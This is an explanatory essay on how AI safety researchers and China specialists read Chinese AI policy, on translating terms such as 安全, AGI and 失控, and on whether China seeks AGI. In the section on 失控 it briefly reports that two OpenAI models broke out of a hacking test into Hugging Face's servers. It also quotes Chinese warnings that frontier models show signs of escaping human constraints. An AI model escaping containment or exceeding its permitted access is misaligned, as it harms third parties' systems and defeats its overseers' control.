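# How AI safety researchers and China specialists understand Chinese AI, and each other

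## The two communities and what each treats as evidence

Two groups of analysts in the United States and Europe shape much of what outsiders believe about artificial intelligence (AI) in China. AI safety researchers study how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including by escaping human control, and how to prevent one. China specialists study the country's politics, economy and technology through Chinese-language sources, fieldwork and personal contacts. The two groups often draw opposite conclusions from the same policy document or new model, although some of the best analysts belong to both.

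Few people know both AI and China well, but others still make arguments that depend on both. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes hearing people around the AI industry repeatedly begin with “Now, I’m not a China expert, but…” and then defend an American strategy that depends on what China will do. They usually claimed that the United States cannot slow down because China will not. Thompson, who says he is not a China expert either, spent two weeks calling and emailing a dozen people who are. Conversely, a person can read every plan that China's government has published and still have no informed view on whether an AI system could soon take over designing its successor.

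### AI safety researchers

AI safety research took shape among philosophers and mathematicians, when there was no dangerous AI system to examine. One early centre was the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* traces its work back to 2005. In 2014 the institute's founding director, Nick Bostrom, published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far more capable than the best humans in virtually every field.

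The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) developed inside that institute. According to GovAI, Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded it in 2018 as the successor to a Yale group from 2016 and an Oxford group from 2017. It became an independent non-profit in 2021. Dafoe had the chance to take a senior role at the AI company DeepMind, and GovAI explained at the time that the university would not allow a dual appointment. Many GovAI alumni have since gone to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so AI safety researchers often know the builders of the leading American models personally. Other hubs are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns and makes grants, and the web forum LessWrong.

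These researchers' greatest fear is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The argument for taking this seriously relies on two other concepts, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and recursive self-improvement. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, though the usual Chinese term for it can also have a looser meaning. Those tasks include AI research, and a system that does this research well could help produce a better system, which could do the research better still. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. If it runs fast, capabilities may outgrow anyone's ability to test them. Sceptics reply that chip shortages, or the time experiments take, could slow the loop drastically.

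The argument doesn't require the machine to be hostile or to belong to any particular country. An AI safety researcher can therefore care a lot about how capable a Chinese model is and little about what the Communist Party wants it for. In *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026), Lily Kuo compared Silicon Valley's fear of an unstoppable AI with a plausible reaction in Beijing, which would be to switch it off, cut the internet and detain whoever was responsible. That reaction depends on the switch still working, which is what people who fear loss of control doubt.

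Compute also matters to this group. It is the computing power, chiefly advanced chips, that developers need to train and run AI, and it appeals to analysts because they can try to count it. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) writes that export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, have left Chinese developers with far less compute. But he also calls those developers incredibly inventive, so a chip count alone is not enough to judge what they can build.

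### China specialists

During the Cold War, when few Westerners could enter China, diplomats and scholars in Hong Kong studied Chinese politics through newspapers and the accounts of people who had left. China specialists still use many of these methods, noting who said something, in which outlet, and in what official phrase. The Decoding China Project, a group of China specialists, compiles a dictionary of terms that Chinese officials use in international affairs and explains how their meanings differ from the usual ones.

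AI became a large part of the work in 2017. That July the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to that plan. Jordan Schneider's podcast ChinaTalk began the same year.

China specialists usually train by learning the language and living in the country. Sheehan, now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, lived and worked in China from 2010 to 2016, partly as a news correspondent, according to his personal page, *About Matt*. Schneider took a master's degree in economics at Peking University. Kayla Blomquist, who co-founded the Oxford China Policy Lab, worked on emerging technologies and human rights as an American diplomat in China, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. The specialists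 who now write about AI had to learn separately how language models work.

China specialists' greatest fear is harder to identify, because they belong to a profession rather than a movement. Many worry that the US and Chinese governments will cause a disaster by misreading each other. Sheehan expects leaders who know nothing about the other side's testing and safeguards to assume that their rival has dropped all caution to build the most powerful system first. Others worry mainly about what a strong party-state would do with the technology.

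### One technology, two stories

Sheehan told Thompson that Americans have always thought about AI in terms of AGI, while Xi Jinping sees AI as an enabler of a huge number of industries. When a model misbehaves or solves a famous mathematical problem, Americans immediately ask whether AGI is close. The biggest Chinese AI policy of recent years, AI+, combines AI with manufacturing, scientific research and much else. Sheehan added that the safety community may still be right, but that it had long been drawn to its conclusion and China's political leaders had not.

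Thompson said that China treats AI almost polytheistically, as one big technological bet among several, while America treats it more monotheistically. This slightly overstates the difference, since in the same answer Sheehan called AI far and away the technology that Chinese leaders care about most. Those leaders almost entirely agree with Americans that AI matters, but differ over what it is for.

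Sheehan was comparing countries, but the contrast also applies to the two groups of analysts. AI safety researchers hold the American view of AI more firmly than most Americans do. China specialists spend much of their time reading documents that treat AI as part of industrial policy, and this has probably influenced their own view.

Sheehan's claim that China evaluates new evidence without the conclusion in mind is open to doubt, because AI+ is itself a conclusion about what the technology will be good for. Zilan Qian, a researcher whose essay Thompson quotes, offers an explanation that applies to both sides. Chinese scientists, who have few chips but a strong robotics industry, tend to imagine human-level AI emerging slowly from machines that act in the physical world, while Americans, who have plenty of chips but weaker manufacturing, imagine a sudden takeoff in software. If each side's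 picture of the future follows from what it already has, Qian argues, neither is well placed to recognise what the other is building.

### Five differences in method

The table gives tendencies, and plenty of individuals depart from them.

| | AI safety researchers | China specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Central question | Can people keep control of AI as it reaches and passes human ability? | Who in China wants what, and what will they do about it? |
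| Unit of analysis | The frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time), its developer, or a whole country as one player | A ministry, company, city government, scholar or single text |
| Preferred evidence | Test results, chip counts, trends, step-by-step argument | Chinese-language texts weighed by author and outlet, fieldwork, interviews |
| Time horizon | The next few years, up to AGI and just past it | The current policy cycle, read against decades of precedent |
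| Typical error | Taking one statement or stereotype for the will of “China” | Expecting AI to follow the path of earlier technologies |

Both kinds of analyst got new evidence in one week of September 2026. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released its V4.1-Flash model, which an AI safety researcher would naturally begin by testing. Irene Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, began instead with a personal blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes kernels, the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently. Liu expected AI to write kernels as well as he does within six months or a year. He kept working on it because he thought other companies' models would end his career anyway. He also cut short a remark about communism for fear of the censors. The post gives evidence of resignation and rivalry that no benchmark could have provided, but it can't show what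 V4.1-Flash is able to do. Although the post went viral, that doesn't make Liu's views representative of DeepSeek, let alone China.

China specialists try to solve that last problem by sorting Chinese statements by source. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development of frontier models, and China's foreign ministry dismissed it as fearmongering. Some observers concluded that China had rejected cooperation on safety. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, separated the official replies from the business press and from their own conversations with Chinese policy experts, and found scepticism more often than rejection. Their method depends on private conversations that readers cannot check, but it is still better than treating one spokesperson's statement as the view of a whole policy community.

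AI safety researchers are more likely than China specialists to collect statements for their content and pay less attention to who made them. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes a warning about human extinction that Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave to the United Nations Security Council. The warning is good evidence of what Zeng thinks. A China specialist would next ask whom Zeng advises and who listens, since how much the warning reveals about Chinese policy depends on the answers.

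Other writing in this field rests on much less evidence. *On Social Reality in China* (alkjash, 2026), a widely read LessWrong post, draws mainly on the generation of the author's immigrant parents and on Chinese dramas, web novels and games. The post is openly labelled “intuitions and anecdotes”, and alkjash asked for corrections from people with direct experience. But it also advises projects that hope to spread AI safety ideas in China, and such advice needs stronger evidence.

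China specialists' strength is their detailed knowledge of how Chinese institutions have behaved so far, but it is also the source of their typical error. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* (2023), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding expected AI to spread through the Chinese economy slowly, as cloud computing and industrial robots had done. One of his reasons was that Chinese companies could not then draw on open-source methods. By September 2026 Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, was publishing an analysis of whether it was safe for China to open-source its best models. Ding may still be right about the pace, but that reason no longer holds.

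Different time horizons also affect how the two groups use precedent. Kyle Chan's *How China became climate-pilled* (2026) argues that Chinese policymakers reached a turning point on climate change in the late 2000s, and that AI safety could likewise become a domestic priority if they stop seeing it as a foreign demand. This account of how Chinese policy changes is more concrete than anything in the theory of superintelligence, but a reader who expects AGI within a few years will ask whether there is time for such a change. The two groups could therefore agree on every fact about Chinese climate policy and still disagree about how it applies to AI.

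### People and bodies in both fields

Ding had already combined the two kinds of evidence five years before that interview. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), published through GovAI at Oxford, uses both his own translations of Chinese policy texts and a numerical index of national capabilities. In it, he acknowledges Dafoe and others concerned with the long-term future of AI, as well as analysts of Chinese technology.

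The report challenged four beliefs: that Chinese AI planning began with the 2017 plan, that it was top-down and monolithic, that China was winning an AI arms race, and that hardly anyone in China discussed AI ethics or safety. On the first, Ding pointed out that the city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan appeared. On the second, he described agencies, companies, laboratories and local governments that each pursued their own interests.

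Ding built the AI Potential Index to test the claim about winning. He divided AI development into four drivers (chips, data, research, and the commercial ecosystem), found proxy measures for each, and estimated the American and Chinese shares of the world total on a scale from 0 to 100. The United States scored 33 and China 17. China led only in data, and the scores would have been equal only if data had counted more than four times as much as each of the other drivers. Ding called the index a first cut and told readers to trust the relative sizes more than the exact numbers.

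On safety, he relied on texts instead of numbers. He translated parts of a book from the research institute of the technology company Tencent. The book called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI, but he noted that other Chinese AI leaders dismissed such talk. His scores are now out of date, but his method of combining translated texts with a measurement that critics can reweigh has held up much better.

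Several organisations now do this kind of work continuously. The Carnegie Endowment's *China AI Initiative* draws on Chinese-language sources, fieldwork and data. Sheehan directs it with Scott Singer, who also convenes Track 2 dialogues, which are talks between non-officials such as scholars and former officials. Qian holds posts at both the initiative and GovAI. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied how a group of prominent Chinese AI thinkers built their own AI safety institute, and MIRI's collection of Chinese statements cites their paper, so findings from one field do reach the other. Singer also co-founded the Oxford China Policy Lab, which aims to reduce global risks from the rivalry between the United States and China. GovAI's board has included Helen Toner, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, and Ding, according to GovAI's *Team* page.

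Concordia AI approaches the overlap from inside China. It described itself in *AI Safety in China #1* as a Beijing-based social enterprise with no government or political funding. Its founder, Brian Tse, advises the World AI Conference and sits on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, according to GovAI's *Brian Tse* page. These positions give Concordia access that no Washington think tank has, but also relationships to protect. Tse is also a participant in the debate as well as a source for it. His *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* argues against the idea that the U.S. can rush AI development because China is supposedly indifferent to safety.

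Some of the money behind this overlap comes from the AI safety side. The Future of Life Institute's page *Oxford China Policy Lab* (2023) lists a $252,000 grant for general support. By July 2022 GovAI had received nearly $3 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also a past funder of ChinaTalk, which has grown from Schneider's podcast into a hybrid of think tank and media outlet. Another past funder of ChinaTalk is Anthropic, whose chief executive campaigns for tighter export controls on China. The grants have not obviously led to agreement. ChinaTalk published Zhang's article on Liu, which quotes at length Liu's reasons for not trusting Anthropic with the most advanced AI.

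### Divisions inside each group

People who know Chinese still disagree about policy. Hawkish China specialists prioritise preserving an American lead, while conciliatory ones stress dangers that both countries share. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington organisation focused on strategic competition, is closer to the hawkish end, but it is also interested in China's internal debate. For example, Channing Lee (2026) set out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* to explain why that debate differs from the American one. Tse is closer to the conciliatory end. Sheehan fits neither label. He wants American and Chinese experts to share ways of testing models for dangerous abilities, but he also says Washington should walk away if Beijing will cooperate on safety only in exchange for looser chip controls.

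China specialists disagree about facts too. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics described himself to Thompson as an outlier for believing that Chinese firms are more committed to AGI and recursive self-improvement than most people think. He cited the stated goals of DeepSeek and its competitor Moonshot, and what other Chinese developers tell investors on earnings calls.

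Among people who fear loss of control, the sharpest split is over what to do about China. Some want an international halt and therefore look for Chinese partners; alkjash, for example, welcomes efforts to spread safety ideas there. Amodei wants to slow down from a position of strength. Sheehan and Zhuang report that, in his essay, he said how much America can slow down depends on its lead over China, and asked for stricter export controls to protect that lead. Advocates of a halt therefore need to know whether Chinese leaders could come to share their fear, while Amodei needs to know how large the lead is and whether the controls preserve it.

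## What "AI safety" and "AGI" mean in Chinese and English

Whether Chinese leaders could come to share the fear of losing control of AI depends partly on what they have already written about it, and most people abroad read that in English. Officials draft a text in Chinese, a state news agency or a private translator publishes an English version, journalists shorten that version, and analysts base arguments on the result. Where the Chinese has two meanings, someone has to pick one, and later readers usually can't tell that there was a choice. Two terms cause most of the confusion: 安全 (anquan), the second half of the Chinese for "AI safety", and 通用人工智能 (tongyong rengong zhineng), the usual Chinese for AGI.

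### 安全, from accidents to the security of the state

English separates safety from security, roughly as protection from accidents and protection from enemies. Chinese uses 安全 for both. The word applies to food and medicines, to computer networks, and to the state, whose political security includes the Communist Party's hold on power. Compounds often make the meaning clear, as in 国家安全, "national security", but 人工智能安全, "AI 安全", is ambiguous. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, warned that it could mean anything from the extreme risks that worry AI safety researchers to keeping politically sensitive material out of a chatbot's answers. Where he couldn't tell from context which was meant, he wrote "safety/security".

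Official translators do not translate 安全 consistently. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting at which top Party leaders set economic and social policy, called for a system to supervise AI 安全. The Party's English version reads "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, that Chinese AI should develop in a 有益、安全、公平 direction, which Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) translates as "beneficial, safe and fair". But the English text of an AI 安全 pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 used "AI safety and security".

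Independent translators also differ. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) translated a heading in a Chinese standard as "main security risks". Alex Colville (2025), writing for the China Media Project, translated the matching heading in a later standard as "main safety and security risks".

Colville was mainly criticizing how foreigners had read the pledge. Singer had taken it as evidence that Chinese and foreign developers agreed on safeguards against catastrophe. Colville read it alongside the standard, which ten of the signatories had helped prepare and which lists violations of "core socialist values" first among 安全 risks. A company could have signed with either meaning of 安全 in mind, or both, and readers can't tell which from the word alone.

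Sheehan learned more about the plenum clause from its position in the document. The drafters put it in the part on national security, in a subsection on public safety and emergency response, after food and drug safety and biosafety and directly after cybersecurity. They covered AI-generated content elsewhere. Sheehan concluded that AI 安全 here meant large-scale dangers to the public, not censorship. The official commentary was less clear. One explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, while an article in People's Daily, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, called for research on "frontier safety technology". He therefore claimed only that the term was beginning to include risks from frontier models, and that outsiders could not yet say which risks or what officials would do about them.

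Colville replied in 2025 that this belief in convergence needed caution, because political security still came first in the rules that companies had to follow. On the narrower question of what 安全 means, later evidence supports Sheehan. In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an article on the problems of governing AI globally, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*. In it, Qing (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion". Qing added that the result might even be 威胁人类生存的重大安全风险, "major 安全 risks that threaten human survival", where 安全 cannot mean censorship. Sheehan calls the passage the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post about Chinese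 statements.

But the same article also uses 安全 in its older senses. Qing accuses certain countries of 泛安全化, treating everything about AI as a security matter, while repeatedly imposing export controls. Qing also urges states not to stretch the concept of national security or to place their own 安全 above that of others. If a translator wrote "safety" throughout, Qing would seem to warn of human extinction and then criticize other countries for caring too much about safety. The broader meaning of 安全 doesn't refute Colville's point, which was more about priorities than vocabulary, because an official can fear runaway AI and still test chatbots for loyalty first.

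### 通用人工智能: three texts, two translations

The Chinese term for AGI is ambiguous because of its word order. In English, "general" describes the intelligence, but in Chinese, 通用 ("general" or "general-purpose") comes before 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence"), so the term literally means "general AI". An order closer to the English, 人工通用智能, exists but is rare. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) reviewed hundreds of Chinese documents and concluded that the usual term meant a search for more broadly capable AI, which might fall short of, match or exceed human intelligence. They preferred the translation "general AI", which the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence also uses in its English name.

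Chinese scholars haven't settled what "AGI" means either, so even a perfect translation would leave the term ambiguous. Yan, in *论通用人工智能之"通"*, an article about the word "general", says it can mean either not confined to a special field or similar to human intelligence. Liu, in *通用人工智能的复杂面孔*, complains that technical writers have no consistent definition or measure of AGI.

According to Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, China's 2017 national AI plan and the documents that followed it rarely mention general systems. That changed on 28 April 2023, when the readout of a Politburo meeting on the economy included the sentence "要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险". The Star, in *AI to drive China's new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023), quotes China's leaders as saying that the country "should attach importance to the development of artificial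 general intelligence". The rest of the sentence is about encouraging innovation and guarding against risk. If 通用人工智能 is translated as "general-purpose AI" instead, the sentence sounds like a remark about ChatGPT, which was then five months old.

Readers interpreted the term in several ways. Heide wrote "general AI" and noted that this was a first for such a readout. The South China Morning Post, in *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, wrote "AGI" but explained it as a more powerful version of current AI. On the day of the meeting, the Chinese brokerage Zheshang Securities, in *政治局会议有哪些值得关注？* (2023), told investors that the term meant machines that think like people and are as versatile, but then pointed them towards smart cars, smart homes and smart appliances.

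The sentence shows that China's top leaders thought general AI worth naming and that they mentioned risk alongside it, but not what they meant by "general". The meeting was about the economy, as the title of Xinhua's *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023) indicates, and the readout doesn't define the term.

A couple of months later, People's Daily ran an opinion article that did explain the term. ChinaTalk described it in early 2025, in a staged debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" over whether China is racing to build AGI. The Skeptic argues that party media usually clarify big announcements afterwards, and that this article was an example. The article referred directly to the Politburo meeting, contrasted 通用人工智能 with specialised AI, and described general-purpose AI as still in its "early stages". The Believer answers that everyone was talking about AGI that spring, so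 the leaders must have discussed human-level machines too.

The Believer is guessing about a closed meeting, whereas the Skeptic is citing a published article. That article is the closest thing to an official explanation of the 2023 sentence, and it contradicts the reading that the sentence was a decision to build superintelligence. But it is weaker evidence than the Skeptic claims. An opinion piece doesn't bind the Politburo, even in People's Daily. And the contrast with specialised AI doesn't rule out human-level ability, since English speakers also define AGI in contrast to "narrow" AI.

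Some analysts continued to translate the term as AGI without hesitation. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington think tank, described AGI as part of "China's operating system for modernization", citing local initiatives since 2020 and the AI+ plan of August 2025. The policies are less definite than this translation suggests. ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that the details of such local initiatives were largely about healthcare, government services and urban management.

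China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, provides better evidence. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, translates the passage as a call to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence" (通用人工智能). The next sentence is about advancing general-purpose large models (通用大模型) in parallel with industry-specific ones. Two contributors to DigiChina's expert forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) disagreed about the term 通用人工智能. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute read it as artificial general intelligence. Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the forum, translated it as "general-purpose AI". She argued that 通用 refers to the uses of the tool, while American definitions emphasise human-like intelligence.

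Qian argues that the drafters would hardly have listed general-purpose large models separately if 通用人工智能 meant only a versatile model of today's kind. Qian thinks a reader could safely take the term to mean general-purpose AI in 2017, but no longer can. This argument is stronger than any that people had in 2023, because it uses the drafters' own distinction rather than a translator's preference. The plan's wording therefore shows that 通用人工智能 means something beyond current large models, but not that the aim is a machine equal to human experts, or when one is expected. The plan's verb is only "explore", and the term doesn't appear in the government's annual work report for 2026, which Costigan takes as a sign that officials see it as a matter for later years. What the term means is a separate question from what China's spending and projects show about its intentions.

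Even the translation "AGI" can mislead a reader who assumes the American meaning. According to Qian, Zheng Nanning, a professor who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, expects AGI to deal with physical surroundings and people as well as process data. An official who heard Zheng could sincerely endorse AGI while imagining something closer to a capable robot than to an automated programmer.

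### What happens to AI safety terms in Chinese

Chinese writers have also had to find words for ideas that AI safety researchers first named in English.

| English term | Chinese | Literal sense | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 对齐 | Lining up | Little; neither word settles whose values count |
| Existential risk | 生存风险 | Risk to survival | Disasters that people survive but never recover from tend to drop out |
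| Loss of control | 失控 | Going out of control | A single incident can count |
| Recursive self-improvement | 递归自我改进 | The same | Some writers prefer 自我进化, "self-evolution", which is vaguer |
| Intelligence explosion | 智能爆炸 or 智能爆发 | Explosion, or outburst | 爆发 can suggest no more than a surge |

Some writers supply the meaning that the Chinese word leaves out. Yu's (2026) Sina Finance column, *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究*, gives the Future of Humanity Institute's full definition of 生存风险, which includes permanent damage to humanity's potential. Without that definition, most readers would think only of extinction. Yu also treats "self-evolution" as another name for recursive self-improvement. When Qing writes that advanced AI agents already show "continuous self-evolution" (持续自我进化), this could mean that recursive self-improvement has started or just that agents keep getting better. Qing's next point, that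 traditional evaluations can't predict what such agents will be able to do, fits either reading.

Qing's term for "intelligence explosion", 智能爆发, has a similar weakness. Some Chinese readers take it as a looser "intelligence burst", according to jacquesthibs. Yu uses the more exact 智能爆炸. The context helps in Qing's case, because the term comes with a warning about goals that differ from what people expect, and a mere burst of progress wouldn't need that warning.

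失控, often translated as "loss of control", needs the most care in translation. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test of their hacking ability and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Zhong (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？*, an article on *Qiushi*'s website, called this a case of 失控. Zhong also used "complete 失控" for the scenario to which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gives a 10 to 20% chance. AI safety researchers reserve "loss of control" for something more lasting, and would more likely call the July incident a failure of containment. Translating every 失控 as "loss of control" therefore makes Chinese articles sound more apocalyptic than they are.

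These terms also affect what foreign researchers find. Wasil and Durgin began their search for Chinese statements on extreme risks with 通用人工智能, and added 生存风险 and 对齐 when they came across them. That is a sensible way to find people who discuss such risks in terms close to the English ones, but it will miss people who do the same work under another name.

Recursive self-improvement is the clearest example. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that fed records of its own work back into training and discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The institute called this a "self-evolving closed loop" (自进化闭环). In February 2026 the company MiniMax said AI was writing 80% of its newly committed code, and used the phrase "infinite agent scaling". Qian counts both as attempts at recursive self-improvement, though neither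 organization used that term in English or Chinese.

Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything. Automating code is useful whatever a company believes about AGI, and a state-backed laboratory has more reason to cite the government's AI+ targets than an American theory. The habit seems to be weakening. jacquesthibs reports that by November 2026, the Chinese developer Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

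### Words that mislead within English

The word "race" can mislead even analysts who read only English sources. It can mean a contest to reach superintelligence first, to have the best models this year, or to spread AI through the economy fastest, and whether China is racing depends on which is meant. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* presents Chinese developers as competing on axes of their own, partly because of what their industry lacks and partly because of what Beijing wants.

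Chinese sources can object to the word "race" and still use the language of competition. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports Chinese experts' objections to a "winner-takes-all lens". Yet the Five-Year Plan uses military metaphors about storming fortified positions, as Martin Chorzempa noted in the DigiChina forum, and includes language about winning the initiative in "fierce international competition".

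"Control" is even more ambiguous, with three meanings. AI safety researchers mean human control over a machine. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) uses the word for control by the state, which it contrasts with growth. Chinese officials use 自主可控, "self-reliant and controllable", to mean not depending on foreign suppliers. In the Chinese readout of the April 2025 Politburo session, *坚持自立自强 突出应用导向 推动人工智能健康有序发展*, Xi asks for AI hardware and software that are 自主可控. *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a discussion in another Party journal, Hongqi Wengao, uses the phrase in the same way for key components and core technologies. An English reader who sees it translated as "controllable AI" will take it as a promise to keep machines under human control.

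Sheehan thought in 2024 that even the leaders' old formula "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" had mostly been about national security and sovereign control. But in a July 2026 speech, Xi combined the very similar phrase 安全可控 ("safe/secure and controllable") with a demand that AI always remain "under human control". ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* treats that speech as putting technical AI safety at the top of the policy agenda.

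"Security" can mean protecting a model from thieves, a country from its rivals or a government from its critics. In the DigiChina forum, Mei Danowski, a specialist in Chinese cybersecurity, wrote about the Five-Year Plan's support for "secure and reliable" information products, and a few paragraphs later called them "safe and reliable". Danowski explained that the policy is meant to reduce dependence on foreign products, but a reader who saw only the second translation could think it was about AI safety.

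Governments can also agree to talk to each other without resolving such differences or agreeing on the subject. Lee reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, whereas Xi had spoken during the visit of keeping AI under human control.

### How to read an official phrase

Five checks catch most of these mistakes, and Qing's warning about human survival is a good passage to try them on.

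The original text is the place to start, because headline writers cut hedges first. Qing, for example, wrote that AI 有可能 ("may") develop unexpected goals and that threats to survival 甚至可能 ("may even") appear.

Next comes the issuing body, which often uses 安全 in its own sense. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, required 安全 evaluations of algorithms in its early AI rules, and Sheehan found that these evaluations were meant to block politically sensitive content and protect users' rights. China Daily writes for foreigners, so its wording is weak evidence of what officials tell each other. *Qiushi*, which has no regulatory power, explains the Party's thinking to domestic readers.

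A source's rank matters as much. A plenum decision or a five-year plan commits the leadership in a way that an article can't. A Politburo study session ranks somewhere in between. CSIS, in its bilingual edition of *坚持自立自强 突出应用导向 推动人工智能健康有序发展* (2025), notes that such sessions can signal which issues senior leaders consider important. Qing's byline gives no title or institution, and, as jacquesthibs says, some readers may take the passage as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Rank also varies within an article. Qing quotes Xi at length, but the sentence about survival is not a quotation from him. Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), which the journal's website posted on 27 November, repeats the passage word for word. The repetition adds no weight, and a tally of Chinese warnings that included both articles would count the same passage twice.

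An official explanation usually follows within weeks or months. On 1 December, People's Daily published Zhang Hongshi's (2026) *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, which explains Xi's call for 安全可控 AI. The article lists 系统失控, systems going out of control, alongside malicious misuse as a source of danger to public safety and ethics, but doesn't mention human survival. However, Zhang heads a regional academy in Guangxi and so is not a senior interpreter of the Party line.

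Finally, a reader should compare the phrase with earlier wording. An expert committee of the science ministry wrote in 2021 that AI should always be under human control. Xi included the same demand in his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 and repeated it in his July 2026 speech. The wording hardly changed in those five years, but a ministry's advisers used it first and the head of the Party later adopted it. A reader who knew only the 2026 speech could mistake it for the first sign of concern. Qing's sentence about human survival would likewise have to appear in a speech by Xi or a Party decision before it could count as the leadership's position.

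## Whether China is trying to build AGI

Analysts judge whether China is trying to build AGI partly by who gets money, whom Xi meets and what companies tell their investors, because the wording of official documents doesn't settle the question. In early 2025 ChinaTalk laid out the competing inferences in a staged debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing the United States to AGI, and a Skeptic. ChinaTalk counted someone as "AGI-pilled" only if they believed that AI would probably surpass people at essentially all cognitive work within years, not decades, and that this justified investment on a huge scale. That definition excludes an official who hopes for AGI by 2045 and a scientist who works on it with no date in mind.

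ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the better case, especially about the government. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon. They treated AI as one of many priority technologies, usually discussed it in connection with uses such as industrial automation, and had started no central AGI project. The leading Chinese labs also had far less money than their American rivals. But ChinaTalk also criticised its own question, because "China" is not one actor. Founders such as DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng dreamed of AGI, policymakers wanted practical results, and investors wavered. By late 2026 the Skeptic's case had held up much better for the leadership than for the labs.

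### Top leaders

Most evidence about Xi and the Politburo comes from speeches, plans and meetings. The Believer cited Gao Wen, a laboratory director who had once briefed Xi on AI. In February 2025 Gao wrote in People's Daily that the field was passing from "weak" to "strong" AI, and that AI was a commanding height in the competition between great powers. The Skeptic cited Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who had said that China would not engage in "unrestrained international competition", though the Believer attributed this to diplomacy. Neither remark is strong evidence, because Gao's laboratory could gain from more spending and Ding had reason to reassure foreigners whatever the leaders were planning.

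Meetings with Chinese leaders are only slightly better evidence. Liang met both Xi and Premier Li Qiang in early 2025, soon after DeepSeek became famous. The Skeptic noted that the best seats at the meeting with Xi went to hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD. Liang and Li supposedly discussed the government's annual work report, in which the government repeated the previous year's AI+ initiative and promised wider use of large models, along with AI phones and computers. Nothing in the report suggests that Liang got help to build AGI, if he asked for it.

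*Does China care about AGI?* (Chan 2026) relies largely on how rarely officials mention AGI. The government's 2017 AI plan refers to it once, in a phrase about mathematical models and theories. The AI+ plan doesn't refer to it directly, and Xi didn't mention it when he called AI a strategic technology at the Politburo's April 2025 study session. The Jamestown Foundation draws the opposite conclusion, citing the same phrase from the 2017 plan as proof that the Party's idea of the frontier has always included AGI. That is too much to conclude from one phrase, which shows that the drafters thought general AI worth some research, but not that they had made it a national goal.

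Chan suggests several reasons for the lack of interest. Officials doubt that today's methods will lead to AGI, and they publish timelines for adopting AI but not for a sudden takeoff in its capabilities. A September 2025 article in The Wire China described their advisers similarly, with most of the influential ones unconvinced that AGI was imminent. Chan also finds little of the American belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins everything. The evidence for this is thinner, because the people Chan quotes aren't policymakers. One is Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, who argued in January 2026 that Chinese teams can quickly replicate a technical approach once someone has shown that it works. Lastly, AI+ looks a lot like Internet+, a 2015 policy for spreading the internet through the economy, and the internet had no single winner.

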